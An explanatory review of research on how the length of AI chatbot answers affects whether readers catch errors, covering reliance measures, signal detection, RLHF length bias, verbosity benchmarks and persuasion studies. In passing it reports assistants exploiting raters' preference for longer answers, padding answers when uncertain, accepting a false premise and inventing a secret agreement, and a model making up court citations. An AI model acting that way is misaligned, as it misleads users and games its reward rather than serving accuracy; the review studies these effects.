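# Response length in AI answers and whether people catch the errors

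## What does it mean to catch an error in an AI answer, and how is it measured?

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT answers questions in prose, usually with some supporting detail. It runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from huge amounts of text which words are likely to follow which. These models still get things wrong, and their wrong answers read as smoothly as their right ones, so users have to judge what to believe. Researchers studied how people rely on automated advice long before chatbots existed. More recently, a few have begun to ask whether the form of an answer, including its length, affects how easily people catch its errors.

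In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) showed some participants an answer to the question of whether more than two thirds of South America's people live in Brazil. The answer said "yes" and supported it with a paragraph that put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million. By those figures, Brazil has roughly half the continent's people, so the "yes" is wrong. A reader who accepts the "yes" without comparing the two figures misses an error they could have caught using only the answer itself.

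A mistake about Brazil's share of a continent matters little, but *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) recounts a more serious case, in which lawyers filed a court brief with six case citations that a language model had made up.

### Reliance and critical thinking

Overreliance means accepting an AI output that is wrong, or accepting outputs without the checking they need. Underreliance means rejecting an output that is right. Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu's *Appropriate reliance on GenAI* defines appropriate reliance as accepting correct outputs and rejecting incorrect ones. The error detection rate is the share of wrong outputs that people judge to be wrong. The rest are missed errors.

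Reliance in this sense is what people do, which may not match what they feel. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that a person may use an answer to save time or effort without trusting it much. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments and similarly concluded that ratings of trust or confidence do not show whether people relied on the right advice.

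Agreement is also an unreliable measure. A reader who already believed that most South Americans live in Brazil will agree with the wrong "yes", but the AI has not changed that reader's mind. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) therefore uses a stricter definition, which counts overreliance only when a person's first decision was right and the person switched after receiving wrong advice. Researchers have not settled on one definition. Of the 22 experiments in the review, ten used the broad definition, ten used the strict one, and two used a scheme that sorts cases by whether the technology's influence helped or harmed the final decision.

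The strict definition requires people to give their own answer before they see the AI's, as they did in 20 of the 22 experiments. Chatbot users rarely do this, and the main experiments on response length show the AI's answer from the start, so only the broad definition applies to them. That definition doesn't separate people the AI misled from people who were already wrong. In the study by Kim and colleagues, many people who agreed with a wrong answer would have given it anyway, because the study kept only yes-or-no questions that fewer than half of 50 pilot participants got right without help. Comparing two versions of an answer to the same question removes most of this problem, because prior beliefs are about the same in both groups. In such a study, the difference between the groups in how often people catch errors deserves more weight than the rate in either group.

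The researchers Fok and Weld, cited by Passi and colleagues, object to scoring by outcomes at all. They imagine a person with a record of 60% accuracy and an AI with a record of 99.999%. If the person is unsure, following the AI is sensible, yet on the rare occasion when the AI is wrong, the outcome-based score counts this as overreliance. Fok and Weld would instead grade the strategy by asking whether the person followed the AI where one should expect it to do better. This is a good objection to treating every missed error as carelessness, but finding out which form of answer leads people to miss more errors still requires counting outcomes.

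Critical thinking is broader than catching errors. Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, describe it as careful attention to a conclusion and the steps, logic and facts behind it. They built their experiment on the Watson–Glaser appraisal, a long-established test that employers use on job applicants. It covers drawing inferences, recognising assumptions, deduction, interpreting information and evaluating arguments. In experiments on AI answers, the term has a narrower meaning that can be scored, which is judging whether an answer and its reasoning are sound. Friedman and colleagues concede that a verdict of "correct" or "incorrect" on the AI's answer does not measure how well participants reason on their own. A person can also reject a wrong answer for a bad reason, or for no reason.

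### Why overall accuracy misleads

A person can catch every error by rejecting every answer, or be 90% accurate without catching any by accepting every answer when nine in ten are right. Overall accuracy combines how people treat right answers with how they treat wrong ones, in proportions that depend on how often the AI was right. It is still the most common measure in the field. Raees and Papangelis found it in 16 of their 22 experiments, and they note that it does not show whether people relied on the AI appropriately.

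An example with invented numbers shows the problem. Suppose readers see short and long answers to the same questions and accept or reject each one.

| Invented figures | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 70% | 85% |
| Wrong answers accepted (missed errors) | 50% | 70% |
| Overall accuracy if half the answers are right | 60% | 57.5% |
| Overall accuracy if nine in ten are right | 68% | 79.5% |

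Readers behave identically in the last two rows. Only the share of right answers differs, and it determines whether long answers look slightly worse or much better than short ones. Overall accuracy is the same for long and short answers when about 57% of the answers are right. But whatever that share is, readers miss 70% of the errors in long answers and 50% in short ones, which a study that reported only overall accuracy would not show.

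In the example, with 1,000 answers, 900 of them right, readers of the long versions reject 135 fewer right answers but miss 20 more errors. The long versions are therefore better overall unless missing an error does at least about seven times as much harm as rejecting a right answer. A missed error is probably not that harmful in trivia, but it easily could be in a drug dose or a court filing.

Experimenters usually include many more wrong answers than a user of a good assistant would see, because otherwise they would need very long sessions to observe enough missed errors. In the experiment by Friedman and colleagues, 7 of the 15 answers were wrong. People's overall accuracy at judging answers in such a session is a poor guide to their accuracy in daily use. Their separate accuracy rates for right and wrong answers are a better guide, although people may become less watchful when errors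 are rare.

### Discrimination and acceptance bias

In the invented example, long answers made readers accept more of everything, correct or not. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, gives a way to measure separately whether long answers also made readers worse at telling correct from incorrect. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes monitoring AI systems in these terms, with an overseer who looks for signs of a problem and may miss them because of a poor display, too little time, or a lapse of attention.

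Imagine that each answer leaves the reader with an impression of how sound it is. Right answers leave a stronger impression on average, but the impressions vary, so they form two overlapping bell curves. The reader accepts everything above some cutoff. Discrimination, written d′, is the distance between the peaks of the curves. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) gives the basic version, in which both curves have the same width and the distance is in standard deviations. At zero the reader cannot tell the two kinds of answer apart. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, apply it to AI advice with the formula

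$$d' = z(\text{share of right answers accepted}) - z(\text{share of wrong answers accepted})$$

Here z converts a share into a position on the normal curve: 50% becomes 0, about 84% becomes 1, and about 16% becomes −1. The position of the cutoff gives the acceptance bias, a person's general readiness to accept outputs whether right or wrong:

$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(\text{share of right accepted}) + z(\text{share of wrong accepted})\,]$$

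A negative c means that the person leans towards accepting, and a positive c towards rejecting.

For the invented short answers, z(0.70) is 0.52 and z(0.50) is 0, so d′ is 0.52. For the long ones, z(0.85) is 1.04 and z(0.70) is 0.52, and d′ is 0.51. Discrimination barely changed, but the bias went from −0.26 to −0.78, which means readers lowered their cutoff and accepted more wrong answers as well as more right ones.

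A lowered cutoff and a low d′ need different remedies. A warning that makes people more suspicious can raise the cutoff again, but they will also reject more right answers. To raise d′, readers need something that helps them tell good answers from bad, such as a source to check or knowledge of the subject. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) makes a similar distinction with different mathematics, separating the probability that a person follows a recommendation from the difficulty of telling cases apart.

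In real data, the bias can run in either direction. Berger and colleagues reanalysed more than 41,000 human judgements from ten datasets, on tasks such as diagnosing skin lesions and spotting faked videos. When people initially disagreed with the AI, they followed its advice in 34% of the cases where it was right and rejected it in 80% of the cases where it was wrong. These pooled rates give a d′ of roughly 0.43 and a c of about +0.63, which indicate weak discrimination and a strong tendency to stick to one's own view. Since the AI was right 77% of the time overall, this reluctance made people less accurate. The result does not transfer directly to chatbots, because most of the advice consisted of labels or scores from predictive models, and the rates cover only cases of initial disagreement.

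Other summary scores can lead to a different conclusion about the same behaviour. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) divides the rate of appropriate reliance on right advice by the rate of overreliance on wrong advice. Its rates take into account people's initial answers, which the invented example doesn't include, but a simple ratio of the same kind falls in that example from 1.40 for short answers to 1.21 for long ones. Only the readers' cutoff moved, but anyone looking at the ratio alone might conclude that they had become worse judges.

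d′ has its own weak points. The two curves may not have equal widths. With seven wrong answers per person, one changed verdict shifts that person's share by 14 percentage points, and a share of 0% or 100% has no finite z at all. The most useful thing a study can publish is the pair of shares itself, from which others can work out d′ and c.

### Measuring confidence instead of acceptance

Participants in some experiments give a probability instead of a yes or no. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked participants how likely a model's answer was to be correct and summarised the estimates with two measures.

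Expected calibration error captures the gap between how confident people are and how often the answers are right. The analyst sorts the ratings into bins, for instance 80% to 90%, takes the difference in each bin between average confidence and the share of right answers, ignores the sign, and averages over the bins according to their size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{conf}(B_m) - \text{acc}(B_m)\bigr|$$

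M is the number of bins, N the number of ratings, and |B_m| the number of ratings in bin m; conf and acc are the average confidence and the accuracy in that bin. Suppose a reader rates 50 answers at 90% and another 50 at 60%. If 35 of the first group are right, accuracy there is 70% and the gap is 0.20. If 30 of the second group are right, the gap is zero. The expected calibration error is then 0.10. Because the formula drops the sign of each gap, an overconfident reader and an underconfident one can get the same score, and one has to look at the bins to tell them apart.

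The area under the curve, or AUC, measures discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one.

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{N_{\text{pos}} N_{\text{neg}}} \sum_{i=1}^{N_{\text{pos}}} \sum_{j=1}^{N_{\text{neg}}} I(C_i > C_j)$$

N_pos and N_neg are the numbers of right and wrong answers, and C_i and C_j are the ratings of a right and a wrong answer. I equals 1 when C_i is higher than C_j and 0 otherwise, though analysts usually count a tie as a half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. If the two-curve picture holds, the d′ of 0.52 from the invented example corresponds to an AUC of about 0.64.

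A reader can do well on calibration and badly on AUC. Someone who rates every answer at 60%, when 60% of them are right, is perfectly calibrated but can't tell which ones to believe. If some feature of the answers raises every rating by ten points, AUC doesn't change, but calibration gets worse for readers who were already overconfident.

Calibration also depends on the choice of questions. Steyvers and colleagues chose questions that covered a wide range of model confidence, so the models answered only 50% to 63% of them correctly. People whose expectations came from easier questions would look overconfident on this set. Confidence ratings also don't measure what people do with an answer. Someone who rates an answer 70% likely to be correct may use it anyway or check it first.

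### Answers that are partly right

All these measures rely on the assumptions that an answer is either right or wrong and that the reader accepts it at a particular moment. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that both assumptions fail for much of what people do with language models. A conversation runs over many turns, and an early suggestion can shape everything the user writes later. A reply may reach a sound conclusion but include a false figure, and the user may keep its outline but reject one of its claims. Career or relationship advice may have no agreed right answer to score it against.

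Researchers could score whether users accept each claim, or compare a user's draft with the final text to see how much of the AI's wording remains. They could follow up with people days or weeks later and ask whether the advice worked out. In controlled studies, they could plant errors and record whether people notice them and whether they check anything. The experimenter knows exactly where a planted error is, but it may be easier or harder to spot than a model's own mistakes.

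A longer answer tends to contain more claims, so more of them can be wrong. A single verdict on the whole answer cannot show that a reader caught one mistake and missed another.

Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that documented harms from overreliance on language models are so far mostly isolated cases, which they attribute partly to a lack of valid measures. They may be right, but the lack of measures is not evidence that more harm exists. They counted reported cases of overreliance among 1,339 entries in a public database of AI incidents. The number of cases grew as AI spread, but their share of all incidents stayed fairly steady. Because the database contains only reported incidents, we cannot use it to calculate how often overreliance occurs per answer read.

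### What "length" mixes together

A longer answer may differ from a shorter one in more than word count. It may contain more information, meaning separate facts, steps or reasons. It may also include an explanation where the shorter one has none. Kim and colleagues use "explanation" to mean the detail offered in support of an answer, whether or not it reflects how the model reached that answer. A longer answer also takes more time to read, if people read all of it.

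Experiments that add or remove an explanation can isolate the effect of its presence fairly well. Kim and colleagues gave the same answer to the same question either as one sentence or with a paragraph of up to 180 words, so any difference between the two comes from the added text. This comparison can't show whether 60 words would have had the same effect as 180, or whether the facts mattered more than the length. The explanation barely changed the time participants spent on a task. For right answers without sources, they spent 1.08 minutes with the explanation and 1.05 without, so many of them presumably skimmed it.

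Another approach is to ask a model for longer and shorter versions of an answer. Steyvers and colleagues did this at three lengths and showed each question about equally often at each length, so the long answers did not simply go with easier questions. The shortest version, around nine words, gave the answer and how sure the model was, but no reason. The short version had a median of 24 to 34 words depending on the model, and the long one 64 to 115. The change from shortest to short therefore adds an explanation as well as length, while the change from short to long adds length and whatever else the model included, in some cases further expressions of doubt.

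Sorting answers by length after the fact is the least effective way to isolate the effect of length. Friedman and colleagues divided 15 answers of 42 to 150 words into thirds by length. Each question had only one answer, so length is tied to the question, and an error that was easy to see for some other reason can look like an effect of word count. They acknowledge that their design cannot separate the amount of information from the time people spent on it, and suggest a follow-up that holds the information constant across versions of 50, 100 and 150 words.

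That would be a clear improvement, but word count would still not be the only difference. If the longer version spreads the same facts over three times as many words, the one faulty step sits among more filler. If the experimenter keeps the density constant instead, the longer version also contains more information. A time limit equalises reading time, but people then read a smaller share of the longer version.

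## Why are AI answers so long, and are longer ones more often right?

The length of an AI answer depends partly on how the developer trained the model. Once a language model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further on examples of good answers. Many then use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which adjusts the model to write the kind of answer people choose when they compare two. If people tend to choose the longer one, the model learns to write longer answers.

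### How training on preferences lengthens answers

Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023), in *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, set out how RLHF works. Raters read a question with two answers and choose the better one. The developers then train a second model, the reward model, to score answers so that the chosen one gets the higher score. Training makes this quantity as small as possible:

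$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\bigl[\log \sigma\bigl(r(y_{\text{chosen}} \mid x) - r(y_{\text{rejected}} \mid x)\bigr)\bigr]$$

Here x is the question, r is the score of an answer y, and E is the average over all pairs. The function σ turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a rater chooses the first answer. A difference of 0 gives 50%, and a difference of 0.4 gives about 60%.

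In the last step, the developers train the assistant itself, written π, to produce answers with the highest average score:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(\pi(x))\,]$$

They often subtract a penalty that grows as the assistant moves away from its earlier behaviour.

Suppose raters choose the longer answer in 60% of pairs, and nothing else separates the answers. The reward model then fits the data best if it scores longer answers about 0.4 higher. The assistant gets the highest average score by writing the longer answer every time, even though raters chose the shorter one 40% of the time. Only the penalty limits this tendency. A slight preference among raters can therefore become a strong habit in the assistant. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites 2024 work by Eisenstein and colleagues, which found that RLHF does amplify a slight length skew in the data.

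A cheaper variant replaces the human raters with another language model. Saito and colleagues put the cost at about $0.05 per comparison, against $0.75 for a person. Any length bias in the rating model then passes to the assistant.

### Do raters favour longer answers?

In 2023, Saito and colleagues tested GPT-4 as a rater. They generated 100 answers to each of three creative-writing prompts and had GPT-4 compare pairs of them in both orders, counting contradictory verdicts as ties. When one answer was much longer, GPT-4 almost always chose it. The longer answers may simply have been better, so the researchers also compared GPT-4's choices with those of people in an existing dataset of conversations. GPT-4 usually agreed with people who had chosen the longer conversation, but much less often with people who had chosen the shorter one. People also tended to prefer longer answers, but less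 strongly than GPT-4 did.

A much larger study a year later found that people were slightly more biased toward longer answers than the model was. In *PARIKSHA*, Watts, Gumma and colleagues (2024) had three people and GPT-4 judge each of 21,690 pairs of answers in ten Indian languages. When the answers differed by 40 to 100 words, GPT-4 favoured the longer one around 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. This preference was weaker when the difference exceeded 100 words, perhaps because the longest answers contained gibberish.

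More recent studies found effects of about the same size. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), reward models and language models acting as judges chose the wordier answer 60.1% of the time and the answer with a structured layout 89.5% of the time. The paper also found an imbalance in these features between the answers people had chosen and rejected in widely used training data. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) describes the length bias in human preference data as consistent but modest, and found that length alone poorly separates chosen answers from rejected ones.

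Some of this preference may be reasonable, since a longer answer often contains more information. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (Borisov, Gröger and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 analysis by Hu and colleagues that attributes most of the advantage of longer answers to the extra information. It also cites a more worrying 2024 study, in which Chiang and Lee gave models questions that already contained the answer, so no calculation was necessary. Models trained with RLHF calculated at length anyway and often introduced errors. GPT-4, acting as the judge, systematically preferred long answers, even when only the short one was right. An assistant trained on such judgments would learn to write longer and less accurate answers.

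Developers have known about length bias for years, and some of their corrections go too far. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested reward models on school mathematics, where an answer can be longer without being more or less correct. An older reward model, built on the small language model DeBERTa, gave wordy answers higher scores, but some of the best recent ones gave them lower scores. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a 2025 study in which Bu and colleagues tested two corrections: balancing the lengths in the training data, and scoring length separately from quality. Both weakened the link between length and reward, but they also made the reward models worse at predicting human choices and more than doubled the failure rate on questions where people wanted the longer answer.

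### How much of the text is unnecessary?

Borisov and colleagues built a test called YapBench to measure how much models write when a short answer is enough. It has 304 English prompts. Of these, 126 ask for a single fact, 118 ask for one line of code, and 60 are messages with too little content to answer, such as "help" or a row of dots. For each prompt, they wrote the shortest reply that is still correct and clear. The YapScore of model M on prompt i is the number of characters beyond that baseline:

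$$\text{YapScore}_i(M) = \max\{0,\; L_i(M) - B_i\}$$

The score compares the length of a model's reply with the length of a baseline answer. One example asks for the freezing point of water in Celsius, and the baseline is "0". A reply that adds the Fahrenheit figure and a note on impurities and pressure has 147 characters, 146 more than the baseline, so it scores 146.

The overall score, the YapIndex, is the average of the model's median scores on the three kinds of prompt. GPT-5, for example, had medians of 272.5, 8.5 and 21, which average to 100.7 characters, or about 17 words. The test covered 76 models, including these:

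| Extra characters (median) | Unclear messages | Single facts | One line of code | YapIndex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 18 | 36 | 14 | 22.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 190 | 49.5 | 21 | 86.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 217.5 | 50.5 | 23 | 97 |
| GPT-5 | 272.5 | 8.5 | 21 | 100.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 334.5 | 86.5 | 257 | 226 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 234.5 | 303 | 741 | 426.2 |
| GLM-4.5 | 1,199.5 | 985.5 | 2,096 | 1,427 |

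GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from 2023, had the lowest YapIndex score of all, but there is only weak evidence that chatbots are getting wordier. Among the 57 models with known release dates, the correlation between date and YapIndex was 0.21, so the date accounts for only about 4% of the variation. Differences between models of the same period are much larger than those associated with release date.

The vague messages drew some of the strangest replies. Given only "42", Gemini 3 Flash wrote about Douglas Adams, the atomic number of molybdenum, the baseball player Jackie Robinson and the character code for an asterisk. Turning on a model's reasoning mode, in which it works through a problem before replying, had no consistent effect on the visible answer. The YapIndex barely changed for Claude Opus 4.5, fell from 426 to 215 for DeepSeek V3.2, and rose from 267 to 800 for Qwen Plus.

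These figures describe models available around the end of 2025, and newer ones have since come out. Borisov and colleagues tested them without a system prompt (the standing instructions a company can place before the user's message), so the same model may behave differently in a finished product. They deliberately chose easy prompts and didn't check whether the answers were right. YapBench therefore shows that models pad simple replies, but not whether a 300-word answer to a hard question is too long.

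### Does length say anything about correctness?

If models wrote more when they were likely to be wrong, readers could treat a long answer as a warning. In *Verbosity ≠ Veracity*, Zhang, Das and Zhang (2024) found some evidence that an earlier generation of models did this. They described "verbosity compensation", in which a model told to be concise still writes an answer that could be shorter without losing information. They compared it to the way people hesitate when they are unsure.

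One study gave 14 models questions with correct answers of at most three words and told them to use a single phrase if possible. It counted any answer of more than three tokens (words or pieces of words) as verbose. GPT-4 was verbose 50.4% of the time, Mistral 7B 74.2% and Llama 3 70B 13.6%. Some of the verbose answers were vague. Asked for the size of a dataset with 3,029 items, one model replied that it was very large. Others listed several candidates. When the correct answer was "bunny costumes", one model listed a pig, a donkey and a rabbit.

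Verbose answers were also less accurate, by up to 27.6 percentage points on a set of questions about research papers. Zhang and colleagues scored each answer by the share of the correct answer's words it contained. If anything, this favours longer answers, so the scoring doesn't explain the gap. They also estimated each model's uncertainty. For models with open weights, they used the probability the model gave to its own words. For closed models, they measured how much repeated answers to the same question differed. Verbose answers came with more uncertainty on all five datasets.

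The extra words didn't necessarily cause the errors, because a hard question can produce both. The test also counted a four-token answer as verbose, so we can't infer much from it about whether a 150-word answer is less likely to be right than a 50-word one.

Farajiamiri, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability under model variability*, compared the lengths of correct and incorrect answers from 34 models to 169 multiple-choice radiology questions. The models answered each question once on its own and once with a report that a separate system had compiled from a radiology knowledge base. With the question alone, the median length was 280 tokens for correct answers and 256 for incorrect ones. With the report, it was 660 for correct answers and 668 for incorrect ones.

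Without the report, Farajiamiri and colleagues found a statistically significant but tiny difference in length, with a Cliff's delta of 0.04. This is the probability that a random correct answer is longer than a random incorrect one, minus the probability that it is shorter. It corresponds to an AUC of 0.52, so picking out the correct answers by length would work hardly better than guessing. The correct answers were the longer ones, which is the opposite of verbosity compensation. With the report, the delta was −0.004, which is practically zero.

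The medians combine all 34 models, whose accuracy with the question alone ranged from 37% to 88%, so they could hide a link between length and errors in a particular model. Still, a reader who doesn't know how a model usually answers has no better information than this. Length could also mislead someone comparing two systems. In the study, models given the report wrote answers more than twice as long, and average accuracy rose from 74% to 81%. But whether or not the models had the report, the length of an answer didn't indicate whether it was right.

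The extra claims in longer answers also complicate comparisons of accuracy. In a small test, *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) had a model answer 50 questions from supplied documents. One prompt asked for a short sentence, one for detail with supporting facts, and one gave no guidance on length. The short answers scored 0.179 higher than the detailed ones on faithfulness, a measure of how well the documents support an answer. After a statistical adjustment for length, the detailed answers scored higher, at 0.824 versus 0.714. The paper concludes that short answers had scored higher only because they made fewer claims. But the prompts differed only in the length they asked for, so adjusting for length removes much of the effect under study. The unadjusted comparison is probably more relevant to readers, who get the answer with all its claims.

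### Does asking for short answers make models less accurate?

Asking for short answers can make a model less accurate, particularly when the question contains a mistake. In *Phare*, Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models questions drawn from reliable sources, satire and misleading posts. One question was which country planned to send elite units to protect French institutions if a particular party won the elections. No country did, but a model that accepted the premise named Italy and described a secret agreement. System prompts such as "Answer the question briefly" made 11 of the 17 models significantly worse at resisting misinformation than neutral prompts did, by up to 20%. Le Jeune and colleagues suggest that brevity leaves too little room to explain why a claim is false. This seems plausible, since naming a country takes fewer words than correcting the question, but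 they didn't test it separately.

In *BenchOverflow* (2026), a reminder to be concise also lowered the share of fully correct answers. For several models, most of the loss came from answers that went from fully to partly correct, so the reminder seems mainly to have removed supporting detail. Whether that matters depends on the user, since someone checking the answer may have needed that detail.

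By contrast, *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (Hakim, 2026) reports that large models became much more accurate on some problems when their answers were kept short. Hakim took the 115 of 1,485 test problems on which small models had done better than large ones, and limited answers to under 50 words for mathematics and 10 words for reading comprehension. The large models' accuracy rose from 40.2% to 66.5%, while the small models' accuracy fell from 84.4% to 81.3%. Hakim concludes that large models make errors because they reason at too great a length.

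This is hard to accept as a general result because Hakim chose problems on which the large models had done badly. Some of those failures probably happened only because of how the prompts were worded. If so, almost any new prompt would raise the large models' scores and lower the small ones'. The large models gained far more than the small ones lost, so brevity may well have helped, but he didn't run the same test on the other 1,370 problems, where it could have done harm. Even among the selected problems, the large models' disadvantage grew slightly on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, from 23.5 to 24.3 points. Prompts that allowed only the final answer lowered accuracy for both groups, which Hakim takes as a sign that writing out some of the working helps.

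Models that reason separately before they reply can give a short answer without reasoning less. *SEER* (2025) tested an instruction to shorten the reasoning itself. Most models reasoned more briefly, and in several cases accuracy stayed the same or improved, but the effects varied between models and tasks. These results suggest that models can often cut padding and some of their reasoning with little loss of accuracy. This is riskier when a correct answer has to reject the question's premise.

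### How length is set today

The default length of a model's answers comes from its training, but companies and users can change it. A company that builds a product on a model can ask for brevity in the system prompt, and users can ask for a shorter or longer answer. Borisov and colleagues note that some models also have a separate verbosity control. Users don't normally see the system prompt, so they may not know whether an answer is short because the question was simple or because the company asked for brevity.

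Asking a model for shorter or longer output works reliably in some cases and poorly in others. Hakim's limits cut the median output of the large models from 197 tokens to 78. In *SEER*, asking for concise reasoning cut its length by more than half for one model on a programming test, but the reductions were generally small. Requests for more text can increase length drastically. In *BenchOverflow*, prompts that demanded a particular length often drove models to the test's limit of 5,000 tokens.

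## Do longer answers make people more confident in them?

The length of an AI answer is a poor guide to whether it is right. The best evidence that people still trust longer answers more comes from a study by Steyvers and colleagues, released as a preprint in 2024 and published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025. They recruited 301 native English speakers in the United States. 122 of them rated ordinary AI answers, and the other 179 rated answers that varied in length and in how much certainty they expressed.

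### How well people judge ordinary answers

Each participant saw 40 questions with a model's answers and explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The multiple-choice questions covered ten subjects at levels from high school to professional exams, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM2 each answered 350. GPT-4o mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o, answered another 336 trivia questions, though the paper lists the model as GPT-4o. On multiple-choice questions, participants also chose their own answer after rating the model's. On trivia, they only gave a rating and were told not to look anything up.

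The researchers compared these ratings with each model's internal confidence, which participants never saw. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word before it writes one. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers took the probabilities of the letters A to D and rescaled them to sum to 1. For trivia, they showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and used the probability of "true".

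In UC Irvine's (2025) announcement, Steyvers described "a disconnect between what LLMs know and what people think they know". The models' internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUC between 0.75 and 0.78. People who read the models' default explanations did worse, with an AUC of 0.59 to 0.60, not far above chance. They also overestimated how often the models were right, especially on the multiple-choice questions.

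Part of this gap may come from how the researchers obtained the explanations. Their prompt told the model which answer it had given and asked it to explain that answer, so the explanation defended a fixed conclusion. Steyvers and colleagues suspect, but didn't test, that something similar happens whenever a model commits to an answer early. They think the model then writes the text that best fits the answer, and that this text sounds assertive even when the model's internal confidence was low. They compare this to people's habit of overrating an option once they have chosen it.

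### What length did to confidence

In the second experiment, every answer had nine versions, which combined three levels of stated confidence ("not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure") with three lengths. Bare answers gave no reasons, short answers came from a prompt that asked for as few words as possible, and long answers had no length limit. With GPT-3.5, the median lengths were 9, 34 and 115 words.

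One question asked what a moving cart and a stationary cart have in common immediately after they collide and stick together. GPT-3.5 correctly chose velocity. The short, confident explanation gave the false reason that velocity is conserved in collisions, when in fact momentum is. The long, confident explanation was correct and included the point that the carts' different masses rule out equal momentum and equal kinetic energy. A reader who knew physics could have learned something from the longer text, but most participants knew little about the subjects.

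Each step in wording from "not sure" to "sure" raised people's confidence, with a Bayes factor above 100 for all three models. People were also more confident in answers with long explanations than in those with short ones (a Bayes factor of 25), and more confident in answers with short explanations than in bare answers (above 100).

A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predict the data:

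$$\text{BF} = \frac{P(\text{data} \mid \text{there is a difference})}{P(\text{data} \mid \text{there is no difference})}$$

The odds of an effect after the experiment are the odds before it multiplied by the Bayes factor. With a Bayes factor of 25, someone who gave even odds that long and short explanations differ in their effect on confidence should now put the probability at 25 in 26, or about 96%. A sceptic who started at ten to one against should end at 2.5 to one in favour, or about 71%. By the convention Steyvers and colleagues follow, a value above 10 is strong evidence for a difference, and a value between 1/10 and 1/3 is moderate evidence that there is none. The Bayes factor measures the strength of the evidence, not the size of the effect, so a value of 25 could come from a small but consistent rise in confidence.

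The longer text didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The average AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for bare answers. The Bayes factor of 0.23 favours "no difference" by about 4.3 to one, so someone who started at even odds should still see a 19% chance that length affects discrimination. Individual AUCs are noisy because each participant answered 40 questions split across three lengths, or only about 13 per length. The Bayes factor also depends on how large a difference the researchers allowed for in advance. They used a standard setting, under which a very small loss of discrimination can easily count as evidence for no loss.

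Both AUCs are lower than the 0.59 to 0.60 for default explanations, probably because the researchers assigned "I am sure" and "I am not sure" without regard to whether the answer was right. Participants who relied on these phrases therefore raised and lowered their ratings more or less at random.

People were no better at judging whether an answer was right after reading a hundred extra words of reasoning than when they saw only the answer. The extra text seems to have made them more willing to believe an answer, whether it was right or wrong.

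### Why length might persuade

Steyvers and colleagues suggest that participants read the explanations shallowly and treated length as a sign of accuracy. They cite psychological research from the 1980s into why the same message persuades some people and not others.

Richard Petty and John Cacioppo, in *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* (1986), describe two routes to persuasion. On the central route, a person thinks through the arguments. On the peripheral route, the person responds to something simpler, such as an expert source or the number of arguments. People take the central route when they are both motivated and able to, for instance because the issue affects them and they know enough about it. Petty and Cacioppo accept that nobody has time to examine every message closely. Chaiken (1980) similarly distinguished systematic processing, in which people work to understand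 and assess the arguments, from heuristic processing, in which they apply simple rules.

In 1984, Petty and Cacioppo tested whether the number of arguments can act as such a cue. Participants read a case for introducing a graduation exam, either the following year or in ten years. The case contained three or nine arguments, which were either strong or weak. The Japanese summary *論拠の質と数は区別しよう* ("Let's distinguish the quality of arguments from their number") reports that when the exam was ten years away, the number of arguments made a difference but their quality did not. When the exam was due the next year, quality mattered instead, and adding more weak arguments made the message less persuasive.

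That experiment changed the amount of content along with the length. Wood, Kallgren and Preisler (1985), in *Access to Attitude-Relevant Information in Memory as a Determinant of Persuasion*, came closer to varying length alone. They also tested whether people who know more about a subject are less influenced by length. They asked 120 psychology students how strongly they favoured preserving the environment, then gave them two minutes to list what they knew about it and another two to list things they had done about it. The researchers used the total number of items each student listed as a measure of knowledge, and divided the students by that total into three groups of about 40.

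One to two weeks later, each student read an interview with an invented biology student who did not strongly support preservation and gave three reasons. The strong reasons cited facts from sources such as the *Wall Street Journal*. The weak ones relied on sources like a friend's father who sat on the board of a car company. Each reason came in a long form (about 160 words on average) or a short form (71 to 83 words). The long form was wordier and more detailed but made essentially the same points, and students in a pretest rated the two forms about equally strong and easy to follow.

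| Opinion after reading (higher means more persuaded, on a 15-point scale) | Long | Short |
|---|---|---|
| Least knowledge, strong arguments | 4.92 | 3.59 |
| Least knowledge, weak arguments | 5.86 | 4.21 |
| Most knowledge, strong arguments | 4.01 | 3.95 |
| Most knowledge, weak arguments | 2.93 | 2.76 |

The long messages were about 1.5 points more persuasive among the students who knew least. Length made almost no difference to those who knew most, but they found strong arguments about a point more persuasive than weak ones. Wood and colleagues attribute the first result to a rule that "length implies strength". They suggest that people learn this rule from experience, since strong cases tend to come with longer and more detailed arguments.

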